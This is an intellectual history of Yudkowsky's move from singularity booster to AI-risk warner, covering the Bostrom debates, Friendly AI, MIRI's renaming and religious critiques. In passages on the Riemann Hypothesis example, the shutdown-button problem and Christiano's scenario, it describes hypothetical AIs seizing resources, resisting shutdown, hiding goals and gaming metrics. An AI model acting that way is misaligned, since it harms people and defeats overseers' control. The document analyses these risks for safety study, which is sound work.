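value of an action = *p* × (its value if life has meaning) + (1 − *p*) × 0

The last term is the same for every action, so the best action is the same whether *p* is 99 per cent or 1 per cent. Yudkowsky concluded that he could always act as if life had a meaning, even without knowing what that meaning was.

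The argument goes wrong by assigning zero value to every outcome if life has no objective meaning. Even if no goal binds every possible mind, people still have goals of their own, and most of them would rather not die. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that life has an objective meaning, and that building the superintelligence would then be 10 units better than waiting. In the other 90 per cent of cases, a machine with no regard for people leaves them 5 units worse off by their own standards. The expected value of building, relative to waiting, is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so waiting is better.

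The more serious mistake was assuming that knowing what is right leads to doing it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had thought of "should" as a pure essence of compellingness, so that any mind that worked out what it should do would have to do it. He had also assumed, without noticing, that this was what people mean by "right". But a mind can know what people value and use that knowledge only to pursue its own goals.

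Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described an objection in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computers to do it. Suppose the AI judges a plan only by the probability that it produces a proof. Using its existing computers gives a probability of 60 per cent, and taking the Earth apart to make more gives 95 per cent, so it takes the Earth apart. It may understand that people would be horrified, but while this helps it predict who will try to switch it off, it does not change either plan's score. A more intelligent version would make better predictions and find better plans, but it would still judge those plans only by the probability of a proof.

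Even in the early argument, human survival was uncertain. In March 1999, Yudkowsky called humanity's treatment by superintelligences a "fifty-fifty coinflip", and he accepted those odds because he thought all other happy outcomes combined were about ten times less likely. That month he also put humanity's chance of making it at no more than 30 per cent, mainly because he expected a nanotechnology war. These were rough estimates. A year later, when the list member den Otter asked where he had got another 30 per cent figure, for a person's chance of surviving an AI, Yudkowsky replied that he had pulled it "out of thin air".

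These messages do not fully match Yudkowsky's later account. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, a post of 24 September 2008, he recalled having assumed that AI, unlike other technologies, could not be dangerous. In fact, he had known for years that a superintelligence might kill everyone, but had assumed that it would do so only for a good reason.

### What the critics said at the time

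Good had raised the question of a machine's aims as early as 1959. The clearest critic on the Extropians' list was Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics. Bostrom (1998) thought a superintelligence could work out any moral system people had in mind. He therefore wanted people to define one that placed great value on human survival, and to give the machine a strong desire to follow it.

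The exchange had begun three days earlier, on 4 December 1998. Bostrom suggested that if postponing the singularity by a year would greatly improve everyone's chance of living through it, the right thing would be to wait. Yudkowsky answered that if waiting was really the moral thing to do, the superintelligences would see that too, and people could leave the matter to them. Bostrom objected that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked, and that recognizing what is good is different from wanting to act on it. He had identified the gap in Yudkowsky's argument almost two years before Yudkowsky began to change his mind.

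Yudkowsky (1998) called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He wanted a machine that looked for correct answers, and he thought ensuring it was kind to humans would be immoral. His better objection was that if the programmers specified a value such as human survival but defined "human" slightly wrong, people might live for billions of years, forbidden to change themselves or even to relieve their boredom. As the machine improved itself, such errors would either cancel out or build up, and nobody could know which. He gave values imposed in this way a 1 per cent chance of producing a paradise where the alternative was extermination.

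Bostrom thought the risk was slim and proposed safeguards, such as a clause that let democratic decisions by humans or their descendants overrule the machine's other laws. He also argued that sparing a few humans who refused to upload was a form of insurance. The universe had plenty of room for them, so little would be lost by letting them live, whereas destroying them would be a terrible crime if human life turned out to have great moral value. He would favour human survival even if doing so were slightly immoral, because people want to survive. He said he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

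Bostrom was right that someone has to give the machine its motives, and Yudkowsky was right that this is very hard to do safely. A democratic override, for instance, protects nobody unless the machine is already motivated to interpret the override as its designers meant it. Bostrom saw this too, and in February 1999 he proposed giving a superintelligence the explicit desire to interpret all its values as its human creators had intended. Yudkowsky tried to design something close to this two years later.

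At the time, though, Yudkowsky doubted that superintelligences would have goals. He considered goals an accident of how human minds work, and he believed he could write an AI that would run without any. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means purposeful behaviour, so an intelligent agent has goals by definition. A military commander may feel no emotion, but he still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

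Den Otter reached a similar conclusion from a much more selfish starting point. In March 1999, he argued that a rational person would delay the singularity at almost any cost until he himself could transcend, which meant being among the first to become superintelligent. A year later, he told Yudkowsky that goals depend on whoever has them, and that objective morality was "wild speculation". Yudkowsky had written that an AI has no point of view, so it is as likely to favour a person or a quark as itself. Den Otter objected that a superintelligence with any goal must stay alive to pursue it, that this requires control over its surroundings, and that other intelligent beings reduce that control.

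Yudkowsky later came to accept much of this. In 2016, he asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps in the case for dangerous AI he denied. The steps Yudkowsky listed included the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the idea that intelligence can serve almost any goal, and instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give an AI similar reasons to take what people need. Caplan (2016) agreed at least that AIs are not "automatically nice". Bostrom had made the same point to Yudkowsky in 1998, and den Otter's remarks about survival and control are an early version of instrumental convergence.

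### A fallback for a meaningless universe

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky traced his change of mind to a small worry in 2000 rather than to any of these critics. He believed he had proved that nobody on Earth could have a legitimate reason to oppose his project, and he hated the idea of people fighting over the singularity. Then he noticed that, even if life was meaningless, some people might want an AI to do particular things, such as not kill them. They would have a reason to support a rival project that respected this wish.

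Yudkowsky thought in particular of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute. Atkins would probably prefer not to die, whatever the truth about objective morality, and Yudkowsky felt that someone who helped him out of altruism should not come to regret it. So he began to work out a backup morality for the AI to use if it found no meaning in the universe, which he saw as patching a tiny hole. But once he could no longer rely on a mysterious "rightness" to guide the AI, he had to think about how a programmer would put values into a machine.

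The archives support this date. In September 2000, Yudkowsky wrote that he now believed, unlike two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals in case there was no "meaning of life". He compared this arrangement to his own goals and said the resemblance was his main reason for confidence that he could build a friendly AI. The AI was to keep its original goals until it found something better, and not discard them merely because it noticed they had no ultimate justification. When others on the list suggested that an AI might come to value diversity on its own, Yudkowsky asked how such a goal would get into an arbitrary piece of source code. He explained that friendliness would be there "because the programming team put it there".

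Yudkowsky was now making Bostrom's point to other people. On 24 September, he complained that he had been explaining it for weeks without effect, and that nobody even bothered to distinguish a final goal from the steps towards it. Samantha Atkins told him that if he wanted to lead the greatest project in human history, he had better learn quickly how to motivate people. In November, Yudkowsky admitted to another member that he had been "somewhat cavalier" about Friendly AI, mostly because he had taken objective morality as the default assumption.

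Bostrom clearly saw the flaw first, but there is no good evidence about whether Yudkowsky learned it from him or rediscovered it. Yudkowsky compared his new position with the one he had held two years earlier, when the two of them argued. Neither the messages from 2000 nor the later posts about the turning points include a statement that Bostrom persuaded him, though an argument can take a long time to have an effect.

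The change was also far from complete. In the April 2001 revision of his principles, Yudkowsky recalled once being sure that "superintelligent meant super-ethical". He added that this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness and love. Friendly AI, he wrote, had made things "a bit more complicated". He still wanted to create the singularity as fast as possible. He could even imagine that people might share the goal of creating a superintelligence that exterminated humanity, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age.

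### *Creating Friendly AI*

In June 2001, the Singularity Institute published Yudkowsky's nearly book-length design for a benevolent AI. By his definition, an AI advanced enough to make plans about the real world was Friendly if its actions benefited humans and did not harm them. The design had to keep working as the AI became far more intelligent than its makers. He therefore ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

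He did not want to give the AI a list of rules. To show why, he imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions want fewer accidents, and each believes its own side is safer. A friendly traffic controller would find out which side was safer and send the cars there, so nobody would need to program in the answer. Ideally, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. It would also redesign itself if somebody later published a better theory of friendliness.

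This was Yudkowsky's attempt to keep what was attractive in the old argument. He still expected the machine to know better than its makers, but he now accepted that they had to give it a reason to care. He was sometimes too optimistic about how much understanding would help, since it would help only if the AI already wanted to act on it. After telling the story of the AI and the Riemann Hypothesis, he remarked that everyone in the audience recognizes the behaviour as unfriendly, and that if an AI fully understood the judgement behind that reaction, there might be no need to compromise on the design.

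Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a similar objection from outside the Institute. His *SIAI critique* argued that values can only come from other values, in reply to the defence that the Institute's guidelines concerned minds that derive their own values. He also accused the Institute of contempt for the democratic process and asked for legal regulation of AI. *Creating Friendly AI* had classed regulation and relinquishment (deliberately abandoning a technology) as policies with a negative effect. Yudkowsky was still debating this in May 2003 with Hibbard, who called the neglect of politics a fundamental error.

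### The decision to stop

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky wrote that he lost his remaining faith in the old plan because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, along with whatever had to happen first. The effect had no mind and did not evolve, but he saw that it had something in common with human intelligence and natural selection. All three were *optimization processes*, which make a narrow range of possible outcomes far more likely than the rest.

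This way of describing the pursuit of goals helped Yudkowsky get rid of a confusion. When people imagine something with a goal, they tend to picture a person, who might have doubts about the goal or realize that it is foolish. They don't expect a physical effect to reconsider its outcome. Yudkowsky now saw a superintelligence as an engine with a model of which actions lead to which results and a *utility function*, a rule that scores the results. With a different utility function, the same engine would steer the world toward different results.

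He then concluded that his 1997 design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use. He did not explain why, but the reason is probably that the machine was supposed to prepare for a purpose it had not yet discovered. Energy and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so if the machine never discovered its own, it would keep collecting them forever.

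In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky described what followed. In 2001, he had still intended to start programming as soon as the Institute had enough money. Now he "knew [he] had to stop" and say that he did not know how to do this yet. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him, but he also refused to excuse himself because he had never had working code. He thought he had lacked a real belief that nature was "allowed to kill" him even if he followed the rules of science and ran the best project available.

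Yudkowsky placed this in late 2002, while LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts the final change in 2003. The date is uncertain because he could not bear to reread his old writing, was unsure of the order of events, and had already accepted one correction from people who were there. The messages from 2000 and 2001 are better evidence than the 2008 posts, and they show a gradual change. The evidence for a dramatic break at the end is mostly his memory.

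### From agents of the singularity to its guards

The aim of the technical work changed too. In 2002, Yudkowsky's best model of what a Friendly AI should value was still "volition-based Friendliness", which meant respecting what individual people choose. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had developed further together. The AI should act where these wishes agreed. In his example, someone asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this should give him box B.

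The proposal met his own objection to Bostrom, since nobody had to write down a final definition of the good. He also wanted to leave people no reason to fight over what the AI would value, a concern that had led him to Friendly AI in 2000. But the improved wishes of billions of people might not agree on very much, and such a calculation is much easier to describe than to program. The plan would also give weight to everyone's wishes without giving anyone a vote on whether to carry it out, so it did little to address Hibbard's complaint about democracy.

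The principles had defined a Singularitarian as a "friend, advocate, defender, and agent" of the singularity, and the main danger was that it would come too late. By 2008, Yudkowsky was writing about researchers who might kill everyone because they had not understood the problem. He challenged readers to name anyone else who intended to build a general AI, admitted they did not know how, and was working on what they did not know. He still described a future that depended on a few people, but they were now distinguished by knowing enough to hold back.

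Some readers were unimpressed by this restraint. One commenter ridiculed the idea that only great self-control kept Yudkowsky's group from writing the code, and added that a position nobody tests can't be refuted. The criticism was fair about the group's ability to build an AI, which it had never demonstrated. It matters less for the warning, because a person can see that a bridge is unsafe without being able to build a better one.

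Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, had a more practical objection. He expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader answered that there is no point in being first to a disaster. That is a good reason for one project to stop, but it wouldn't prevent other projects from continuing.

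Yudkowsky and Bostrom ended up largely on the same side. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, they discussed how to keep AI safe as it approaches human intelligence. The old inference still has defenders. *A Critique of MIRI's The Problem*, written shortly before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book in September 2025, argued, much as Yudkowsky could have in 1998, that an AI that keeps improving itself must arrive at "Superwisdom" and would not pursue human extinction.

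In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligence the aims its makers intend, and that if anyone builds one with anything like current methods, it will kill everyone. In 2001, Yudkowsky opposed government bans on such work. He and Soares now want governments to halt it worldwide through a treaty that covers every country, and to be ready to enforce the treaty against those that refuse to sign.

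## The case that the word was a liability and the concern stands without it

Yudkowsky had stopped trying to hurry the Singularity by about 2003, but he worked for the Singularity Institute for another decade, and strangers kept drawing conclusions from its name. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan recalled that his first interview with Yudkowsky, in 2008, had gone badly because he took him for a disciple of Ray Kurzweil. When Horgan questioned him again some years later, Yudkowsky had stopped using "Singularity", which he called a suitcase word into which people had packed too many incompatible meanings.

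This suggests a second reading of the history, in which the name was an accident. On this reading, the danger from AI never depended on a singularity, so dropping the word left the concern unchanged.

### An argument with no date in it

The case for worrying about AI can do with three premises:

1. People may build AI systems that far exceed human ability.
2. Such a system may have goals that conflict with what people want.
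3. People may be unable to correct or stop it once it acts on those goals.

If all three hold, people could permanently lose control of their future, so it makes sense to work on the problem before anyone builds such a system.

The first premise does not require predicting a date. Yudkowsky told Horgan that nobody has a graph of progress towards the point where AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement, so nobody can know whether that point is near or far. He would say only that it should not be much above the human level, because humans can already do computer science.

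Horgan also asked whether Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, believed in the Singularity. She answered that this was like asking whether she believed in robotic trucking. She was confident that driverless trucks would replace ordinary ones. But if people had a word "robotruckism" that also covered a set of technical claims and an economic theory, she would hesitate to say she believed in that. She confidently forecast an intelligence explosion but was less sure of the other claims that "the Singularity" covered.

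Her caution follows from a rule of probability that Yudkowsky cited in the same interview, that two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. Suppose someone thinks superhuman AI is 60 per cent likely. If it is built, they see an even chance that it would come by 2045 and, independently, an even chance that people would merge with it. The probability of all three is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 15 per cent. A person who rejects "the singularity" because that combination is improbable should still take superhuman AI seriously.

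The second premise doesn't depend on speed either. The imaginary AI that took the Earth apart to prove the Riemann Hypothesis would be no safer if its programmers had needed two hundred years to build it. The better objection is that the great number of possible bad goals doesn't necessarily make a bad goal likely. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, discuss a comparison by the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most ways of designing an aeroplane would leave some of its windows open. Twenty windows can be open or shut in more than a million combinations, and only one has them all shut, but passengers are safe because engineers deliberately choose that one.

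AI developers will also choose deliberately, and if progress is gradual, they may see weaker systems misbehave in time to correct the design. Burden and colleagues accept this but worry that an AI's ability to hide its goals could improve suddenly. Nobody can yet check a machine's goals as easily as an engineer can check whether a window is shut, and that is enough to support a premise qualified by "may".

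The argument for the third premise uses a problem that Nate Soares and others found with shutdown buttons. Suppose a system maximizes its expected score and can get 10 by finishing its task. If the designers set the score for being shut down at 2, the system has a reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If they set it at 15, the system has a reason to behave badly enough that someone presses it.

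Setting the value at exactly 10 turns the button into insurance. Take a reckless plan with a 10 per cent chance of scoring 20 and a 90 per cent chance of scoring nothing. On its own it is worth 2. But if the system can get itself shut down whenever the plan fails, the plan is worth

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 10 = 11

which is better than the safe 10. The difficulty applies to systems that maximize a score in this way, and it is uncertain whether advanced AI will do so. It has nothing to do with how fast computers improve.

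In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) set out an argument that does rely on curves before putting it aside. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years when they farmed, and every 6.3 years under industry. Farming therefore shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 246, and industry by a factor of about 144. Another jump of similar size would bring it down to between nine and sixteen days. It is hard to imagine such an economy without minds much faster than human ones, so some people take the pattern as evidence that such minds are coming.

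Two jumps are weak evidence of a pattern, and Bostrom wrote that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". He also thought the risks would deserve serious study even if an intelligence explosion were known to be fairly improbable. The concern therefore doesn't depend on predicting a date. It doesn't depend on expecting a utopia either, since someone who thinks life with a well-behaved superintelligence would be dull still has good reason to avoid a badly behaved one.

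Good's intelligence explosion is harder to remove from the argument. In Burden and colleagues' summary, the classic argument begins with a sudden leap to a superintelligence that can dominate the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that slightly worse versions of a technology usually come first, especially when many people are trying to build it. Burden and colleagues think the danger remains even without a sudden leap. In one of Christiano's own scenarios, people gradually hand over policing, companies and factories to AI systems trained on measures such as reported crime. The systems get better at reducing reports of crime, which is easier than preventing it, and people lose control with no single turning point.

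Yudkowsky was less willing to give up the idea of an intelligence explosion. He told Horgan that MIRI's work would prove unnecessary if there were no such explosion and no superintelligence, if the methods for controlling weaker AIs also worked on stronger ones, or if all sufficiently advanced AIs were bound to be nice. He thought all of these conditions improbable, but they show that he still relied on Good's idea of an explosion after he had dropped the word "singularity".

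### The wrong critique

Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, described the problem in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*. A potential supporter had sent the Institute's short summary of its work to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's technology curves, apparently without reading the summary, which did not mention the curves. Muehlhauser wondered how often this happened. A friend in Britain avoided the word when discussing AI risk because people there thought the Kurzweil version was "a bit mental".

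Muehlhauser blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book for changing what most people understood by "singularity". He suggested four possible new names for the Institute: the Center for AI Safety, the I. J. Good Institute, Beneficial Architectures Research and A.I. Impacts Research. He said the Institute almost certainly would not change its name within the next year.

Readers liked the name "Center for AI Safety" best, though one asked who would want to join people worrying about the safety of something that did not exist yet. Several thought "Beneficial Architectures Research" sounded like a project to improve buildings. Hardly anybody outside the community had heard of Good, and one reader suspected that a "Good Institute" would be mistaken for a charity or a religion. "Center for AI Safety" and "AI Impacts" later became the names of organisations.

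Not everyone agreed that the name was the problem. One reader wanted better evidence than an anecdote before the Institute did anything as expensive as changing its name, and suggested adding a line to the website's header instead. This reader also thought the researcher might well have read the summary, which described an AI that would "snowball" past some threshold through a cascade of self-improvements. Someone new to the subject could easily mistake that for accelerating change. If the researcher made that mistake, a new name would not have been enough. But another reader knew a prestigious academic who had dismissed the Institute because of its name, and others pointed out that explaining the different kinds of singularity made things worse because it sounded like a doctrinal squabble.

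Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, reached a similar conclusion after years of trying to organize a serious debate on the subject through conference sessions and an edited volume in which critics replied to each essay. He found that people used the same word for a machine superintelligence that might destroy humanity and for a merger with technology that would free humanity from disease and ageing. He thought this ambiguity had caused endless confusion and helped make the debate look illegitimate. Critics also attacked the plots of films about robot uprisings, although the writers he took seriously worried about machines that were indifferent to people.

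### The sale and the new name

By then another organisation had nearly the same name as the Institute. Joshua Fox (2013) explained the difference in *The Singularity Wars*. Singularity University, founded in 2008 with Kurzweil as its driving force, taught people about new technologies and encouraged them to use these to help humanity, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". Fox thought the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word, and that the University had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense. Its graduates used "Singularity" as the name of a school, and would say that they had been "at Singularity" last week.

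The confusion extended to the Institute's own board. Fox had understood that Kurzweil sat on it until 2010. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he could tell from the minutes, there had been a miscommunication, and Kurzweil had not known he was a member for most of his time on the board.

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute brand and singularity.org. The Institute would continue under a new name, not yet chosen, and would help produce the Summit in some later years. The University planned to widen the conference to cover energy, medicine, entrepreneurship and design. Muehlhauser said tactfully that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000. The money would help the Institute expand its technical research, and he wanted to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

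The organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. It acknowledged that the new name did not explain what it did, and presented this as an advantage. In its market research, researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name. They had also warned that an organisation's activities can change, and universities had learned to give their departments very general names. MIRI's mission was still to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society.

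Fox was delighted that the two sides had settled the matter with a sale, because he had expected a stupid squabble over the word. If "the Singularity" now meant exciting gadgets, he wrote, it was "time to stop using the word". He thought the Institute had also shed an embarrassment by dropping "artificial intelligence", a phrase that had been taboo in the software industry since the field lost its funding and reputation around 1990. Fox had worked for a company where nobody used the phrase even in private, although one of its founders had a degree in the subject. That taboo did not last, which shows that a disreputable label can recover if the technology behind it starts to work.

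### A contract and an embarrassment

Two motives for the name change are on record. The official one was that the Institute had sold its brand and agreed by contract to take another name, so that nobody would confuse it with the University. The other was that the old name was embarrassing in front of academics, a problem Muehlhauser had discussed at least three months before the sale.

The Institute changed its name sooner than Muehlhauser had expected because of the contract, but the contract does not explain why it was willing to sell. An organisation that valued the name could have kept it and put up with the confusion. The Institute had already begun to turn towards mathematics. In November 2012, a few weeks before the sale, Yudkowsky, Christiano and two others spent a week working on logic and probability. People who do that kind of work were the most likely to dislike the old name.

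The Institute changed its intended audience as well as its name. In *Greetings From The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that Michael Anissimov, who had handled much of the Institute's publicity and worked hard on the Summits, had left in January 2013. Muehlhauser attributed the departure to the sale and to "major changes" in how the Institute communicated with the public.

During the naming discussion, a hostile commenter accused the Institute of swindling donors by dropping a name that helped them easily recognize a crank organisation. The commenter argued that an honest group would decide what it did and then describe it, but the Institute was looking for the words that would bring in the most money. The commenter also said that calling itself a centre for AI safety would be a lie, because it did nothing about the safety of self-driving cars. Another reader disliked the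 tone but agreed that changing to a more euphemistic name looked suspicious.

The charge of fraud is weak, because the Institute discussed its reasons on a public website and continued to publish what it believed. The old name was also a poor warning sign, since it led at least one expert to refute a claim the Institute did not make. But the commenter was right that an outsider learns less from a bland name. Even Fox thought "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" was perhaps too broad, because any AI laboratory could have used it.

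### Taking the word out of the books

Muehlhauser's own writings changed names too. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time at the Singularity Institute, lists a "Singularity FAQ" and a book, "Facing the Singularity". The book became *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013), though an old comment on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* still uses the first title. A paper from partway through the change (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) uses "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as names for the same chain of events, and gives the Institute's new name next to an email address at singularity.org.

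Replacing the word "singularity" did not separate the ideas it had covered, and this is clearest in Muehlhauser's FAQ. When he first posted the *Singularity FAQ* in 2011, a reader complained that it collected predictions of different things, because what Kurzweil expected in 2045 had little in common with what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser agreed and revised it. The text later reappeared as MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, with some of the sentences readers had criticized in 2011. Its answer on when an intelligence explosion will happen still begins with Kurzweil's "transformation in human capability" by 2045, then cites an Intel executive who expected humans and machines to merge by 2048. If anything, Kurzweil's forecast fits the new heading less well than the old one.

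In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" in favor of more precise terms. He wrote that people had used it confusedly in many senses, and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". He considered most of these senses and connotations irrelevant to his argument. He kept the terms "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence", and may have kept older assumptions along with them.

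Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in *Superintelligence*, but some reviewers recognized the idea and used the name they knew. *Pacific Standard* headlined its review *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, and the reviewer compared Bostrom's careful distinctions between fast and slow takeoffs to disputes about the order of events at the Second Coming. *Review of Superintelligence* (2016) described the book's story of technological progress as one developed through "the singularity".

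The word mattered less to people who worked on machine learning. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early technical agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from the poor design of real AI systems. Researchers then built small tests for such behaviour. Burden and colleagues describe a set of simple grid-based games used to test whether a program would cause harmful side effects or collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted. The best algorithms of the time did very badly. These games tested the old worry about a machine's goals in experiments small enough for anyone to repeat.

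In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) describe two main definitions of the field. The broader one, which they prefer, includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias and the loss of privacy. The narrower one covers only catastrophes caused by future systems. Researchers often endorse the broader definition but behave as if they believed the narrower one. Neither definition mentions a singularity, and a person could work under either without having heard of one.

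That supports the second reading, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the narrower idea is as old as the phrase "AI safety". They illustrate this with MIRI's warning that a system given slightly wrong objectives would probably have incentives that "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. The Institute's priorities remained near the centre of the field after it dropped its old name.

### The philosopher who kept the word

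Chalmers had shown in 2010 that there was another way to make the subject respectable. Chalmers called the academic resistance to the singularity "a shame", and he kept the word while removing nearly everything that made people laugh at it. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than any human, and AI++ as one that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument then had three steps:

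1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each step of Chalmers's argument holds only if nothing such as a war or a decision to stop intervenes. He used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years. He distrusted extrapolations from hardware because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms.

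Philosophers could and did engage with this. Two years later, Chalmers replied to 26 contributions on his article, still using the word. So the word did not prevent serious discussion when the person using it had a page to define it and a reputation that made readers patient. The Institute had neither advantage with strangers who saw only its name. Bostrom had a whole book in which to define the word and still thought it more trouble than it was worth.

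### What the name had brought in

The name had attracted people and money for twelve years, so it was more than a liability. When one reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested handing the Summit to a separate organisation, another replied that the Summit provided much of the Institute's revenue. Others said that the brand was valuable, and that people who looked up Kurzweil's singularity would come across the Institute. Some of them would be clever and already comfortable with strange ideas about the future.

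The label could be useful, as Chalmers's case shows. He had been interested in these ideas since he was a student, but it took the Summit invitation to get him to pursue them. So the Institute's own conference helped produce the academic article that its admirers could cite instead of Kurzweil. Even the sale of the brand raised money for mathematicians. A critic could say that the field relied on the word while it was useful and disowned it once it had more respectable allies.

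Part of the reply is that none of this affects the argument. When Horgan said he had described the singularity as an escapist fantasy, Yudkowsky answered that nobody can forecast facts about the world by psychoanalysing the people who discuss them. Whether a machine can keep improving itself depends on facts about algorithms. By the same reasoning, the fact that Kurzweil's curves attracted a donor is no reason to reject the three premises.

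The field also grew mostly after it had dropped the word. Burden and colleagues write that new researchers and funding arrived after 2014, when Bostrom's book and the success of deep learning (the training of large neural networks) drew attention to the subject. The Institute kept its existing supporters too. Muehlhauser reported that a fundraiser that opened on the day of the sale had brought in $230,000, twice its goal. The concern also had roots outside the Institute. Besides Good, Burden and colleagues point to Turing and to a 1974 article, "The Ignorance Explosion", about ultraintelligent machines that might make humans redundant.

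We can learn little from this history about the years in between. In the same account, Bostrom and Yudkowsky did the most to turn speculation into a subject of study during the 2000s, and Yudkowsky was working at the Singularity Institute. He needed supporters who would pay for research on a problem that almost no university took seriously, and people already excited by the singularity were the obvious ones to ask. Nobody can count the serious researchers who stayed away because of the name, so we cannot know whether a duller name would have worked better.

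A duller name would also have misrepresented the founders' plans in 2000. They chose "Singularity" because it was accurate. The Institute's work later changed, and one reader joked in 2012 that the Singularity Institute "was for AI before it was against it". By the time Muehlhauser proposed replacing the word, it had become a misleading description of that work.

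## The case that the movement is a religion of the end times

Changing the Institute's name could keep strangers from mistaking it for a branch of Ray Kurzweil's following, but it didn't address an older complaint that people who expect a superior being to arrive soon and end death appear to have a religion, whatever they call it. If so, their forecasts might be based more on an ancient hope than on anything they know about computers.

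The best-known version of the complaint is a joke that calls the singularity "the rapture of the nerds". Many American evangelicals expect a Rapture in which Christ will carry believers up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Readers usually trace the joke to *The Cassini Division*, a 1998 novel by the Scottish writer Ken MacLeod, in which a character dismisses the singularity as the Rapture for nerds. Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross made the phrase the title of a 2012 novel, and *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) cites them for it. The joke doesn't settle whether the singularity could happen, even in MacLeod's novel, where uploaded minds exist and have taken over Jupiter.

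### What the scholars studied

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, turned the comparison into an academic argument in the article *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008). It identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. Geraci found the same elements in popular science books, chiefly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. These books describe a human body that learns slowly, forgets quickly and soon dies. They predict that technological evolution will produce a virtual world of superintelligent machines, which people will enter by uploading their minds. Even the dead will return, as simulations accurate enough to count as the same people. Geraci's book of the same title added interviews with roboticists and users of the online game Second Life.

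Geraci thought the authors had absorbed these themes from the culture around them, although nearly all of them rejected its God. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) uses Japan as a comparison. Shinto priests there often held rituals when factories installed their first robots, and Japanese ideas about robots drew on a belief that spirit can be present in ordinary objects. This suggests that the technology alone does not determine the stories people tell about it, though two cultures are a small sample. Geraci wanted people to discuss the religious ideas openly, whether or not the predictions were plausible, because those ideas affected research funding and government policy.

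The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn recognised the same lineage from her own experience. She had studied at a Bible college and lost her faith before she read Kurzweil, and she found in his promises much of what she had given up. She traced the word "transhuman" to an 1814 English translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes what happens to the poet as he rises towards heaven. Her evidence is memoir and the history of ideas, so it explains well how one person could move from Christian hope to transhumanist hope, but it doesn't show how many people did.

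Moravec and Kurzweil belong to the accelerating-change school, and the description fits them well. It fits the Singularity Institute less well, because Yudkowsky did not expect progress alone to save anyone. But he hoped for much the same things. In the passage on Apotheosis, he wrote that he could not show an abused child any evidence of powerful forces for good. He could only say that some people cared and were working to create that power. He came close to saying that he wanted to build the powerful force for good that religious people believe already exists.

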